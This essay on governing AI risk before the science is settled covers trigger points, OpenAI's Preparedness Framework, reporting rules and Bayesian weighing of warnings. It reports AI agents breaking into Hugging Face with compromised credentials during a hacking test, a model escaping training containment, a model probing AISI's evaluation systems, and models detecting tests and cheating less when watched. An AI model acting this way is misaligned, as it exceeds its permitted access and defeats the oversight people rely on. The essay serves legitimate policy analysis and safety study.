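# Acting on Early Warnings Before the Science Is Settled: Trigger Points in AI Risk Governance

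## Why decisions on AI risk come due before the evidence

AI companies keep releasing more capable models, and each release requires someone to decide whether the model is safe enough to sell, what protections it needs and whether the government should have a say. The people deciding seldom know how large the risk is. Researchers can show that a model answers hard virology questions or finds software flaws, but they cannot yet say how likely it is that someone will use it to cause a disaster. Decision-makers cannot avoid the choice by waiting for better evidence, because leaving a model on sale without conditions is also a decision.

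This difficulty is usually called the evidence dilemma. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), general-purpose AI, meaning models that can do many kinds of task, changes quickly, while evidence about its effects on society takes time to collect. A government that acts early may entrench an ineffective or harmful measure, but one that waits for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to the danger.

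The governments that met at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England, commissioned the series to which this document belongs. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chairs it. More than 100 experts contributed, and an advisory panel with nominees from more than 30 countries and international organisations gave technical comments. The writers had full discretion over the content and recommend no particular policy. But, speaking for himself in September 2026, Bengio told the UN Security Council that it faced an unprecedented threat and called for action now (*Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*).

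Other bodies describe the dilemma slightly differently. The first edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) warned that a sudden leap in capabilities could make it impossible to reduce the risk. When the United Nations (2026) announced the first findings of its 40-member scientific panel in July, it said that by the time the evidence is clear, "it may be too late to act on ...". UN News (2026) wrote that the technology may have moved on before enough data exist. Evidence can therefore arrive after the damage is done, or arrive in time but describe a model that nobody uses any more.

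### Warnings, alarms and trigger points

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI ran an internal test of its models' hacking skills. The models worked as agents, taking many steps without a person directing each one. According to the Hindustan Times' *UN panel raises questions about the way AI models are currently trained*, the agents got onto the internet and used stolen or compromised credentials to break into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in search of answers to the test. Nobody has proved that a future model will escape human control and do grave damage, but the break-in is an early warning because it makes that harm look more likely than it did in June.

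Five terms describe what happens between evidence like this and a response to it. The examples of a false alarm and a missed warning are invented.

| Term | Meaning | AI example |
|---|---|---|
| Immature science | A field whose methods cannot yet settle the question a decision depends on | Testers can score a model on biology questions but cannot say how far that score raises the odds of an attack |
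| Early warning | Evidence that raises the probability of a serious harm before the harm has occurred or anyone has proved it | Agents under test break into an outside company's systems |
| False alarm | A warning that people act on although the harm was not real | A developer holds back a model for fear that it helps novices make a pathogen, and later trials show that it gives them no help |
| Missed warning | A warning that nobody acts on although the harm was real | A developer puts an agent's escape down to a software bug, and a later model gets out the same way and shuts down a hospital's network |
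| Trigger point | An observation, agreed in advance, that starts a stated action | A developer promises that if a model passes a set test of hacking skill, release will wait until named safeguards are in place |

Bengio and colleagues call research on measuring what AI models can do and what effects they have "immature." They contrast it with older safety-critical industries, where a system often has to meet a numerical reliability threshold. Computer scientists cannot yet give a robust figure of that kind for an AI model.

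The examples of false alarms are invented because it is hard to show that a real warning was false. Someone would have to know that the harm was never coming, and a precaution that works prevents the harm that would have proved the warning right. In 2025 several developers released models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. If no attack ever follows, that would be expected whether the fear was groundless or the safeguards worked.

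### Why the evidence lags

Evidence lags further behind for some AI risks than for others. Researchers can already study real cases of fraud with AI-generated media and of AI use in hacking. For dangers that depend on future capabilities, they must rely on modelling exercises, laboratory studies and theory. Bengio and colleagues concentrated on risks at the frontier of AI capability because the dilemma is most acute where the risks are least understood.

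The most familiar cause is the speed of AI development. Developers keep releasing models while researchers design a study, recruit participants, analyse the results and put them through review, so a laboratory trial can end up describing a model that newer ones have overtaken. In the year before the 2026 edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, the longest programming tasks that agents could reliably complete went from those that take a human programmer under ten minutes to those that take about half an hour. Yearly publication proved too slow for the report itself. A short update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) came out in October 2025, and Bengio's foreword gives the pace of the field as the reason.

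The 2026 edition also became outdated quickly. Published in February and based on evidence published before December 2025, it judged that current systems lacked the capabilities for a loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it. The break-in at Hugging Face happened five months later, in July. The UN's scientific panel, which Bengio co-chairs, then reported on the incident to the General Assembly. Researchers had long warned of a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allows it. The Hindustan Times quotes Bengio as saying that all of these had now come together "in a real system, not a laboratory". People did stop the attack, so the February judgement may well have been right when it was made, but it was still a poor guide to what happened in July.

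Laws have the same problem to a greater degree, because major legislation takes years to draft, negotiate and implement. For instance, some existing rules set a developer's duties by the amount of computing power used to train a model. Developers have since learned to improve performance by using more computing power when the model answers, which a training threshold does not count.

Developers also hold much of the evidence. They know what data went into a model, what went wrong during development and how the model did on internal tests, but they publish only part of this, sometimes for sound reasons such as security. Outsiders cannot simply repeat the work. Bengio and colleagues put the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars, and they note that the companies have internal systems more capable than any the public can use. UN News points out that many safety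 assessments come from the companies themselves. As one would expect, details of the July break-in at Hugging Face emerged gradually. In mid-August, Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) were still passing on new details in *AISN #79*, an issue of the AI Safety Newsletter, about how the agents had communicated and collaborated before the attack.

This part of the lag is the easiest to shorten, because developers already have the evidence and only need to share it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a summary of where AI researchers worldwide agree, tells policymakers they can support the research by setting up ways for developers of the most advanced models to report what they know.

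Reporting helps much less with the worst harms, because they have never happened. Insurers can price car accidents because there are so many of them. There is no record of AI-assisted pandemics, and a society could only get one after suffering the harm it needed to prevent. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a *UCLA Law Review* article on how societies have managed dangerous technologies, describes a similar problem in nuclear power, where severe accidents are so rare that most people and institutions in the industry will never go through one. Nuclear engineers can still learn from smaller failures, as airlines do, and AI developers can do this to some extent with incidents like the one in July.

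Experiments can supply only some of the missing evidence. To find out whether a model can help build a weapon, testers might have to make it do some of the dangerous work. Models have also become better at distinguishing tests from real use, so a reassuring test result may not hold after deployment.

Even a long period without disaster is hard to interpret. In the early 1970s, some biologists feared that recombinant DNA, genetic material spliced together from different organisms, might escape from a laboratory and cause a catastrophe. Experts assessed the risk, the research went ahead, and no catastrophe followed. The *UCLA Law Review* article tentatively counts this as a success but acknowledges that it can also be seen as a lucky gamble.

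### The Collingridge dilemma

A government that waits for clear evidence of harm often cannot fix the problem once it has that evidence. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, gave the classic account of why in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early on, a technology is easy to control, but nobody knows enough about its harmful effects to justify controlling it. By the time the effects are plain, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018), because companies have invested in the technology, people have arranged their lives around it, and both resist change.

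Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and Educational Technology*, recast this as a formal argument. A technology is either at an early stage, when nobody knows what to change, or at a late one, when change is hard to make. Either way, the would-be regulator faces an undesirable consequence.

Chlorofluorocarbons were already in large-scale use when Molina and Rowland worked out in the 1970s how these chemicals damage the ozone layer. Controls followed, but according to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, hazards with a newly discovered mechanism have consistently taken longer to control, and involved more conflict, than hazards that scientists already understood.

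In some respects, AI is no longer easy to steer. More than a billion people use conversational AI every week (UN News, 2026), and a small number of models underlie applications in healthcare, finance and other fields. At least one step, publishing a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), cannot be undone.

The Collingridge dilemma does not always hold, however. The *UCLA Law Review* article reviews some forty years of experience and finds that industrial democracies have controlled many technological risks rather well. Sometimes the technology was new but the way it did harm was familiar, as with most air pollutants. In nuclear power and aviation, knowledge of the worst accidents was poor, but a limited number of competent organisations ran the systems and could build in layers of safety. The article puts AI among the harder cases, the diffuse and loosely defined technologies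 for which knowledge and control are both weak. That seems right for AI as a whole, but less clearly so for the most advanced models, which cost so much to train that they have few developers, and a regulator can at least find those developers.

Collingridge also advised favoring decisions that can be corrected, by keeping several technical options open, avoiding dependence on any one of them, and choosing designs that still perform tolerably when something goes wrong. Genus and Stirling complain that people who cite his dilemma seldom engage with the rest of his argument. Collingridge's advice applies to rules as well as machines, because a bad rule can also become entrenched. For example, a duty to report incidents that lapses after two years is less risky than a permanent ban, however the science is settled.

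### One standard of proof or several

Governments and companies can wait for the science on some decisions about AI risk and act on warnings for others, as long as the responses don't all have to meet the same standard of proof. People who argue about AI risk often sound as if they had to choose one approach.

If the government needed proof that AI agents will cause a catastrophe before it could respond to the Hugging Face break-in, it could not ban agents, which seems sensible. But it also could not demand OpenAI's records of the incident or pay for a study of how agents escape, and those steps could produce the proof. If reasonable suspicion were enough for any response, the government could take both steps, but it could also ban all AI agents based on one summer's incidents.

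Most of the disagreement disappears if governments don't apply a single standard of evidence to every action. A government can pay for the study on a guess, demand the records because of the break-in, and wait for much stronger evidence before it bans a product. It then waits for the science only where a mistake would do serious harm. Criminal law has long worked this way. A police officer may ask questions on a hunch but needs stated grounds to search a house, and a court convicts only on proof beyond reasonable doubt.

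The recombinant DNA episode went much the same way. Research stopped while experts assessed the danger, without anyone having to prove that a catastrophe would happen, and resumed under tighter laboratory rules once the experts were confident enough. Pausing was easier because the scientists were a small community and many of them were publicly funded. Companies racing each other to release products will not stop as readily.

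Setting a separate standard of evidence for each measure still leaves some hard cases. An order that stops a developer from publishing a model's weights does needless harm if the fear is unfounded, and it is useless if it comes a week late. The evidence required for such an order should depend on the harm that an error in either direction would cause, which separate standards alone do not settle. They do confine the dispute to that order, so the study and the record-keeping can go ahead in the meantime.

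An argument about fisheries helps explain why the standards should be settled beforehand. Ludwig, Hilborn and Walters, cited in the *UCLA Law Review* article, argue that when nobody knows how much fishing a stock can bear, political pressure pushes people to make the optimistic assumption and allow a bigger catch. A company with a finished model and a rival close behind has a similar motive to find a worrying test result unconvincing. A standard that it accepted a year earlier, before it knew which model would fail, is harder to argue away.

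The proposal to be tested is that different responses to AI risk should require different amounts of evidence, and that the people responsible should set those amounts before the evidence comes in. The 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* pointed in this direction when it said that early warning systems, some of which trigger specific measures when new evidence of a risk appears, "may reduce this dilemma". The caution in "may" is justified, because the same edition listed what sensible thresholds for such measures would be among the questions on which researchers still wanted progress. A trigger point also can be no better than the test that sets it off, and for AI that test has to come from an immature science.

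## Research that may start on a guess, and action that must wait for evidence

Speculative research is the study of a risk that may not exist. It can start before anyone has proved the risk, but it still costs money and takes up the time of people who could have worked on something else. A gated action, such as a ban on a product, is one that the people in charge may take only once they have specified evidence.

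Action should require more evidence than research because acting on a mistaken suspicion can do more harm than studying it. Suppose a funder worries that AI agents could learn to copy themselves onto other people's computers, and a $2 million study finds they cannot. The funder has lost money it chose to risk, but has learned something. A mistaken ban takes a product away from people who had no say, and the developer may permanently lose customers. It is also harder to discover that a ban was a mistake. A study is designed to test the suspicion, so it usually shows if the suspicion was wrong, but a model that nobody may use produces little evidence about whether it was dangerous.

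Researchers can start a study once someone can describe plausible steps by which the harm would come about. Acting on the risk requires evidence in proportion to the losses the action would cause, including losses to outsiders, and to how hard it would be to reverse. For example, delaying a release by a week requires less evidence than banning it permanently.

Some research should not have to wait even for a story about how harm might occur. Testers who give a new model open-ended tasks and look for anything worrying have no particular harm in mind. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the safety policies of twelve AI companies against 65 criteria drawn largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Most of the companies scored near zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks. The scores cover only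 written commitments, and some companies may do more than they promise. Still, it is odd that they promise so little here, since looking for unknown risks would restrict nobody.

### OpenAI's two lists

OpenAI has built a version of this distinction into its safety policy. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) deals with capabilities that could cause severe harm, which the company defines as thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI makes a capability a Tracked Category if the risk it creates meets five criteria:

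- **Plausible:** someone can identify a causal pathway from the capability to severe harm.
- **Measurable:** testers can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for that harm.
- **Severe:** at least one plausible version of the threat ends in harm on the scale above.
- **Net new:** nobody could bring about the same outcome, at that scale or cost or with that kind of attacker, using the tools of about 2021 and no frontier AI.
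- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** people feel the harm at once, or no feasible measure can put it right.

The list has three capabilities: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI tests for them before each major release and has set two thresholds for each. In biology and chemistry, for example, a model reaches the "High" threshold if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI promises not to release such a model without safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk. At the "Critical" threshold, the company also promises safeguards during development, and says it will halt development until it has worked out what those safeguards should be.

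Other companies choose which risks to focus on in a similar way. The Frontier Model Forum is a consortium of large US technology companies. Its *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) justifies special measures for some risks on the grounds that they are large in scale, have a credible pathway to extreme harm, and could have instantaneous or irreversible effects.

OpenAI puts five more capabilities on a second list, the Research Categories. For these, it promises to develop its account of the threat, work on ways to measure it, and publish summaries of the findings where feasible. It also names a possible response for each.

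| Research Category | What the model could do | Possible response |
|---|---|---|
| Long-range autonomy | Carry out a long series of actions, enough for a serious cyberattack, without a person directing it | If the model is also High or Critical in a Tracked Category, report on safeguards against the model itself misbehaving; decide on further measures later |
| Sandbagging | Behave differently in safety tests from how it behaves in real use | Find a way of testing that overcomes this, or assume a cautious upper limit on the model's ability |
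| Autonomous replication and adaptation | Survive, copy itself, resist shutdown and gather resources | Make this a Tracked Category |
| Undermining safeguards | Deceive its overseers, collude with monitoring models or sabotage safeguard code | If the model is also High or Critical in a Tracked Category, show that the safeguards hold up anyway |
| Nuclear and radiological | Help someone create a nuclear or radiological threat | Heighten safeguards in consultation with the US government |

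The Research Categories therefore involve a little more than study. If a model hides its abilities in tests, for instance, OpenAI ought to interpret the results differently. But none of the five categories has its own capability threshold, and two of the responses apply only to a model that has already crossed a threshold on the tracked list. If a model learned to copy itself across the internet, OpenAI's written response would be to move that capability to the tracked list, and someone would still have to write the thresholds.

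### A severe risk that nobody can measure

When a risk meets four of the criteria but is not "measurable", OpenAI studies it and delays safeguards until someone develops a good enough test. The company gave roughly this reason for leaving long-range autonomy and self-replication off the tracked list, saying that its accounts of these threats were not yet mature enough. Much of the expertise needed to build a nuclear weapon is classified, so an AI company cannot fully study how much its models would help someone build one, however severe the harm could be.

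There is a decent case for the criterion. If nobody can test for a threshold, the company's managers have to rely on intuition to decide whether a model has crossed it, and if they have a product ready to sell, they will probably decide it has not.

However, measurability is the only one of the five criteria that describes the state of the science rather than the danger. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objects that a risk does not go away just because researchers need more time to quantify it. On this view, OpenAI should define High and Critical levels for these capabilities even without a test, judge models qualitatively, and treat a model as High if it suspects the model has reached that level. The blogger also regrets that OpenAI dropped "unknown unknowns", a category in the first version of the policy that covered threats no one had yet identified.

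The criterion also creates a bad incentive, because a company decides how much to spend on developing a test and takes on new obligations if the test works. OpenAI promises to invest in such tests but sets no deadline. Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, sorted the policy's provisions by how strongly they bind the company. They found that the policy requests research into AI going "rogue" and into nuclear and radiological weapons, without systematic testing, and that it demands nothing. Hardly any voluntary document could meet that standard, so this is partly a criticism of company policies in general.

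It matters more for research than for safeguards because a company can let a study lapse without outsiders noticing. In the summer of 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026).

The break-in at Hugging Face that same month fits OpenAI's description of long-range autonomy fairly well, since it was a cyberattack made up of a long series of actions that no person directed. OpenAI had listed that capability for study fifteen months earlier, but the capability did damage before the company had settled on a way to measure it. Tracking it might not have prevented the break-in, because OpenAI could have set the threshold too high, and it was already tracking hacking skill.

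OpenAI has since changed its position somewhat. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), posted in August, it announced that it would revise the framework because it needed a broader approach. It had also written a companion policy, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet its duties under Californian and European law. That policy describes three tiers of loss-of-control capability in words. A model in the middle tier does the work of an expert human on complex tasks and can reliably evade detection across various tests. OpenAI calls most of these tiers exploratory and says they may change substantially.

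The companion policy also records that OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold because it could not rule this out. If the company applied that practice to the exploratory tiers, it would do most of what thezvi asks. Other developers have gone further in their written policies. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* names loss of control as one of three areas of catastrophic risk, alongside chemical and biological weapons and cybersecurity. But naming a risk does not guarantee safeguards against it. Stelling and colleagues reviewed the twelve policies and found that, for loss of control, most companies describe open research questions where one would expect protective measures.

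For a risk that meets every criterion except measurability, the sensible course is between study alone and full safeguards. The company can describe the dangerous level in words, set a date for reviewing it, and take modest precautions in the meantime, such as closer monitoring of the models most likely to reach that level. A drastic measure, such as withholding a model indefinitely, would still need better evidence.

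### Rules that produce evidence

Governments have a similar middle option in rules that restrict developers only slightly and produce information that everyone else lacks. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) distinguishes substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their AI systems, from process regulation, which limits how they do it. A ban on a food ingredient is substantive, while a requirement to print nutrition facts on the packet is a process rule.

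They argue that poor scientific understanding of a risk can be a legitimate, though not necessarily decisive, reason to postpone a ban. But it is also a reason to introduce reporting rules sooner, because scientists learn about the risk partly through reports.

Casper and colleagues list 15 objectives for regulation of this kind, none of which depends on any particular risk being real. Governments could require developers to register their most advanced models, including those meant only for internal use, and to report serious incidents promptly. They could also require developers to assess the risks of their models, let an independent party do the same, and document how much computing power they use and whether they have procedures for shutting a model down. The law could protect whistleblowers. Courts could compare a defendant's documentation with that of its competitors, which would give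 each company a reason to keep up with the most careful one. By the paper's count in February 2025, the European Union had nine of the 15 fully in place and the United States had one, a government institute for AI safety. California has since passed a transparency law.

Process rules, such as registration requirements, can also use a crude trigger. The computing power used to train a model is a poor guide to how dangerous the model is, so a government that banned models on that basis would ban some harmless ones and miss some dangerous ones. If it used computing power to decide which companies must register, the worst likely result of setting the threshold too low is that a few companies would register unnecessarily.

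Developers may not collect all this evidence unless they have to, as Casper and colleagues explain. Lawyers warn companies against putting dangers in writing, because an engineer's email about a design flaw can help the other side win a lawsuit. A company that follows this advice has fewer records to hand over when a regulator asks.

One of the two objections the paper considers is that the 15 objectives would burden developers. Casper and colleagues reply that the burden is generally far lighter than that of substantive rules, and that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have already publicly committed to the most burdensome items, such as risk assessments. That is a good answer for those three companies, but a weaker one for a small developer that has made no such commitment and has no compliance staff. This is a reason to apply the rules only above a certain size or cost.

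The other objection is that reporting rules are a slippery slope towards overreach, because the information they produce could lead to bans or lawsuits. Casper and colleagues accept that this happens, but answer that any later restriction would follow because policymakers found the information persuasive, and that a democratic society hardly needs protection from learning about the products it uses. This answer seems right but incomplete, because policymakers can misread information and an agency set up to collect reports may look for more to do. Specifying in advance what kind of report would justify a restriction would help with both problems.

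A more serious difficulty is that rules about how developers work can require much more than paperwork. OpenAI has long monitored the training runs it considers riskiest, and in the summer of 2026 it expanded the monitoring to cover more of the training and testing of its advanced models. In its August post, OpenAI estimated that the monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it monitors. A law requiring every developer to do the same would be an expensive form of process regulation. A rule that an outside assessor must approve each model before release would also regulate process, but if the assessor took six months, the rule would have the same effect as a six-month ban on release.

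A government therefore cannot decide how much evidence a rule needs from the label alone. It also has to consider what the rule costs and how easily it could be repealed. Most of the 15 objectives require developers to write things down and show them to someone. Such rules cost little and are easy to repeal, so the argument that ignorance is a reason to act is sound for them.

### When the research is itself dangerous

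Studying AI risk, unlike studying a volcano, can sometimes make harm more likely, because somebody has to build and run a dangerous model to find out what it can do.

Good testing makes this problem worse. To learn what a determined attacker could get out of a model, OpenAI tests a version that almost never refuses a request on safety grounds and gives it the best supporting software available. This is the right way to find the upper limit of a model's ability, but it means the version in the laboratory can be more dangerous than the one on sale. The Hugging Face break-in began in a test of hacking skill, the kind used to decide whether a model needs safeguards.

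OpenAI responded by putting conditions on its own research. According to OpenAI, it immediately stopped running frontier models on its research computers wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet, then let work resume case by case. For two weeks, it also paused one kind of training on the latest models it meant to release, and it put its largest planned training run on hold while it gathered evidence from smaller ones. Under the new monitoring rules, staff who receive a top-priority alert are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

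By then the company had a second reason for caution, having concluded on August 7 that a forthcoming model, Astra, might have reached the Critical threshold in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed in September that it had. Astra was the first OpenAI model to do so. With the right tools, it could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

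Containment failed again under the new conditions. On September 20 a model in training used a flaw in the network's configuration to reach the internet. Detection had improved a good deal since July. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the monitoring system flagged the incident within 15 minutes and that a person began looking into it three minutes later. OpenAI then stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*.

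In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) set out a more general rule. The company now trains its frontier models without live internet access, and a model must pass one safety review before it moves from research to employee use and another before public release. Conditions like these also delay safety work, since the paused work included tests and studies meant to make models safer. OpenAI said in August that it was moving safety and alignment work to the new, more secure systems first.

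Mirror-image bacteria are a harder case, because the danger is still hypothetical. Proteins and DNA could each exist in a left-handed or a right-handed form, but living things use almost entirely one form of each. A bacterium built from the opposite forms might evade the immune systems of people, animals and plants. Nobody has made one. Some of the 38 scientists who wrote about the risk in *Science* in December 2024 had been working towards mirror-image cells, and the group argued against making mirror-image bacteria unless compelling evidence emerges that it would be safe.

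The scientists could not prove that a mirror-image bacterium would cause a disaster, but restricting the work would do little harm, since no industry depends on such bacteria, whereas an organism that spread in the wild might be impossible to recall. They saw no need to restrict work on individual mirror-image molecules, which cannot reproduce. This fits the principle that more harmful actions need stronger evidence. Frontier AI training is a harder case because stopping it is expensive, and a developer that stops alone may fall behind.

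### Findings that spread, and studies that never end

A study can be safe to carry out but unsafe to publish. Suppose testers find a way of phrasing questions that gets a model to explain how to make a pathogen more infectious. The developer needs to know so that it can fix the problem, but if the testers post the wording online, nobody can take it back. The testers could start the study on a guess, but they need good reason to think it safe to publish the full result before they do so.

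Casper and colleagues suggest giving the public redacted documents and the authorities complete ones. OpenAI reserves the right to redact what it publishes, both for safety and to protect its intellectual property. A reader of the redacted version may not be able to tell which reason applied, but a regulator with the complete version could check.

Research can also do harm when it takes the place of a decision. It costs little and sounds responsible, so it appeals to people who want to avoid action. Casper and colleagues point out that industries called for more evidence to delay regulation in the disputes over tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change. S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, helped run such a campaign but later turned against it, calling a demand for scientific proof "always a formula for inaction and delay."

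Some requests for more evidence are sincere, and some suspected risks turn out to be nothing. Sincere requests are easier to recognise if the people making them say what they expect to learn and by when. Casper and colleagues complain that four milestones for evidence-based AI policy, proposed by seventeen researchers in 2024, fail on this point. One milestone is a taxonomy of AI risks, but such taxonomies already exist, so it is unclear what would count as reaching it. OpenAI's Research Categories have a milder form of the same problem. The company promises to review them periodically but doesn't say how often, and only for self-replication does it name a result that would move the capability to the tracked list. If the agreed evidence for an action already exists, a new study can run alongside the action but is no reason to delay it.

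Most research on AI risk can still start on a guess. Surveys, theory, interviews with weapons experts and tests on models already on sale need only a concern and funding. If a failed experiment could hurt people outside the laboratory, or if publishing the result would give a dangerous method to anyone who wanted it, researchers first have to show that they can contain the experiment and keep the dangerous details from spreading. They still don't have to prove that the suspected risk is real. OpenAI's record in 2026 suggests that containment is hard to show for the most capable models.

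## What an early warning is worth as evidence

If costly action has to wait for evidence, someone has to judge how much each warning counts as evidence. A warning is strong if it is much more likely to appear when the danger is real than when it isn't. If a model writes a story in which a computer takes over the world, that shouldn't change anyone's mind about whether the model is dangerous, because dangerous and harmless models have both learned from many such stories and either might write one. People should take it much more seriously if the model copies itself onto an outside server without being asked, because few harmless models would do that.

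Statisticians measure the strength of a warning as evidence with a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of seeing the warning if the danger is real divided by the probability of seeing it if the danger is not real. A ratio of 1 means the warning is worthless as evidence. A ratio of 10 multiplies the odds of danger by ten, so odds of 1 to 1,000 become 1 to 100, which is still low.

### Six kinds of warning

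The table runs roughly from the weakest kind of warning to the strongest.

| Kind of warning | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Theoretical argument | There is a plausible way for the harm to come about | Whether real models will behave as the argument assumes |
| Forecast | Roughly when a capability will arrive if a trend continues | Whether the trend will continue, and whether anyone will misuse the capability |
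| Laboratory demonstration | A model behaves dangerously under conditions that researchers set up | How often those conditions arise in ordinary use |
| Capability test | How well a model performs a set of dangerous tasks | Whether the model or its users would attempt them, and whether real defences would stop them |
| Near miss | A harmful course of events began and stopped short | Whether good protection or luck stopped it |
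| Incident with harm | Harm of this kind does happen | How large or how frequent later harm will be |

An argument ranks low as evidence because a clever person can make a persuasive case for a danger whether or not it exists. Arguments can still help researchers decide where to look. On LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, one reader commented on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, a post about the Hugging Face break-in. The reader said that people had predicted such an event in outline long ago, but admitted to having had no accurate picture of how the agents would reason.

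Forecasts add a date to a warning, but the date is unreliable. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests the most advanced models, estimates the length of the hacking tasks a model can complete on its own. In November 2025 AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 it shortened the figure to 4.7 months. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026), two new models had beaten that trend by May. AISI could not say whether they were an exception or the start of a faster trend. Progress outpaced both estimates, so anyone who had relied on them would have prepared too late rather than too early.

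A laboratory demonstration involves a real model, but the researchers choose the situation. In one experiment, AISI tested cases where the task history already contained reasoning about sabotage. When Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview continued the sabotage, its reasoning did not match its outward behaviour in 65% of cases, compared with 5–8% for two other Claude models. That ability is worrying, but few ordinary tasks begin with sabotage already under way.

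Capability tests measure skill more systematically. Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete both of AISI's simulated network attacks. It finished a 32-step attack on a company network in six of ten attempts and an attack on an industrial control system in three of ten. AISI cautioned that its results do not show how models would fare against a company defending itself. It also notes elsewhere that a model that cheats on a test may look more capable than it is.

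In a near miss, nobody has planned the dangerous behaviour. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* describes a test that AISI had made unsolvable by mistake. One model kept going and tried to get into AISI's own evaluation systems from an outside service, which set off a security alert. The attempt did no damage, but AISI said it could have succeeded against less secure systems.

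The stronger kinds of warning also tend to come later. People can make an argument decades before the harm, but an incident is only available as evidence after someone has been harmed. The ranking holds only for warnings about the same danger. A careful biology test is much better evidence of whether a chatbot can help a novice make a virus than an incident in which agents break into a company, which is very little evidence of that.

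### What one test result does to the probability

Suppose that 5% of new models are dangerous in some particular way. A test flags 90% of the dangerous models, but also 20% of the safe ones. Out of 2,000 models, 100 are dangerous and 1,900 are safe. The test flags 90 of the dangerous models and 380 of the safe ones, 470 in all, so the probability that a flagged model is dangerous is 90 out of 470, or about 19%. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in light of new evidence, gives the same answer in one line:

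(0.90 × 0.05) ÷ (0.90 × 0.05 + 0.20 × 0.95) ≈ 0.19

A flagged model is therefore still probably safe, even though the test catches nine out of ten dangerous models. Safe models are so much more common than dangerous ones that false alarms outnumber correct flags by about four to one. But the flag nearly quadruples the probability that the model is dangerous, which is a good reason to run another test, though not to ban the model permanently.

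A clean result is more informative here. Of the models that pass the test, 10 are dangerous and 1,520 are safe, so a clean result lowers the probability that a model is dangerous from 5% to about 0.7%.

The answer also depends on how dangerous a person thought the model was before the test. Someone who thought it had a 1% chance of being dangerous should move to about 4% after a flag, and someone who started at 30% should move to about 66%. They can agree about the quality of the test and still disagree about whether to release the model.

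These figures are invented, and real testers would struggle to measure the true ones. To find out what share of dangerous models a test catches, they would need a set of models they already knew to be dangerous. Researchers can deliberately train small models to misbehave, but nobody knows how closely these resemble a model that became dangerous by accident.

### When the model recognises the test

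The calculation assumes that a dangerous model behaves the same way in the test as elsewhere. Suppose instead that dangerous models recognise the test, and half of those it would have caught now pass. The test then flags only 45 of the 100 dangerous models. Among the 1,575 models with a clean result, 55 are dangerous, or about 3.5%, which is about five times the earlier share. A clean result is therefore only slightly reassuring, since the probability was 5% before the test. A flag is also weaker evidence, because the test catches fewer dangerous models but raises as many false alarms, so a flagged model now has about an 11% chance of being dangerous.

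AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that this problem has become hard to avoid. AISI tested a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic's newest model for approved organisations. In 96% of cases, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend.

A clean result loses value only to the extent that a model which would misbehave elsewhere behaves better because it has noticed the test. A model can notice a test without behaving any differently, just as a person who suspects that a shop has cameras may have had no plan to steal. Replacing one half with 96% in the calculation would therefore be a mistake.

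Anthropic has published a more useful figure. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that the company's reviewers found signs that awareness of being tested had shaped a real choice in 43% of Mythos 5.2's automated audit transcripts, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. But cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of whether the choices got better or worse, or by how much. Without that estimate, readers cannot tell how far to discount the audit.

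One small experiment did measure a change in behaviour. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) tested Fable 5.2, which is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2 with stricter safeguards. Given a task with a tempting shortcut, it cheated in 34% of attempts, but in 7% when an added line said the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. The older Fable 5.1 barely changed, from 57% to 53%. The author did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative, and most tests do not include such a line. But if the dangerous models in the example above reduced their failures by the same proportion, a clean result would leave the probability of danger at about 5%, where it started.

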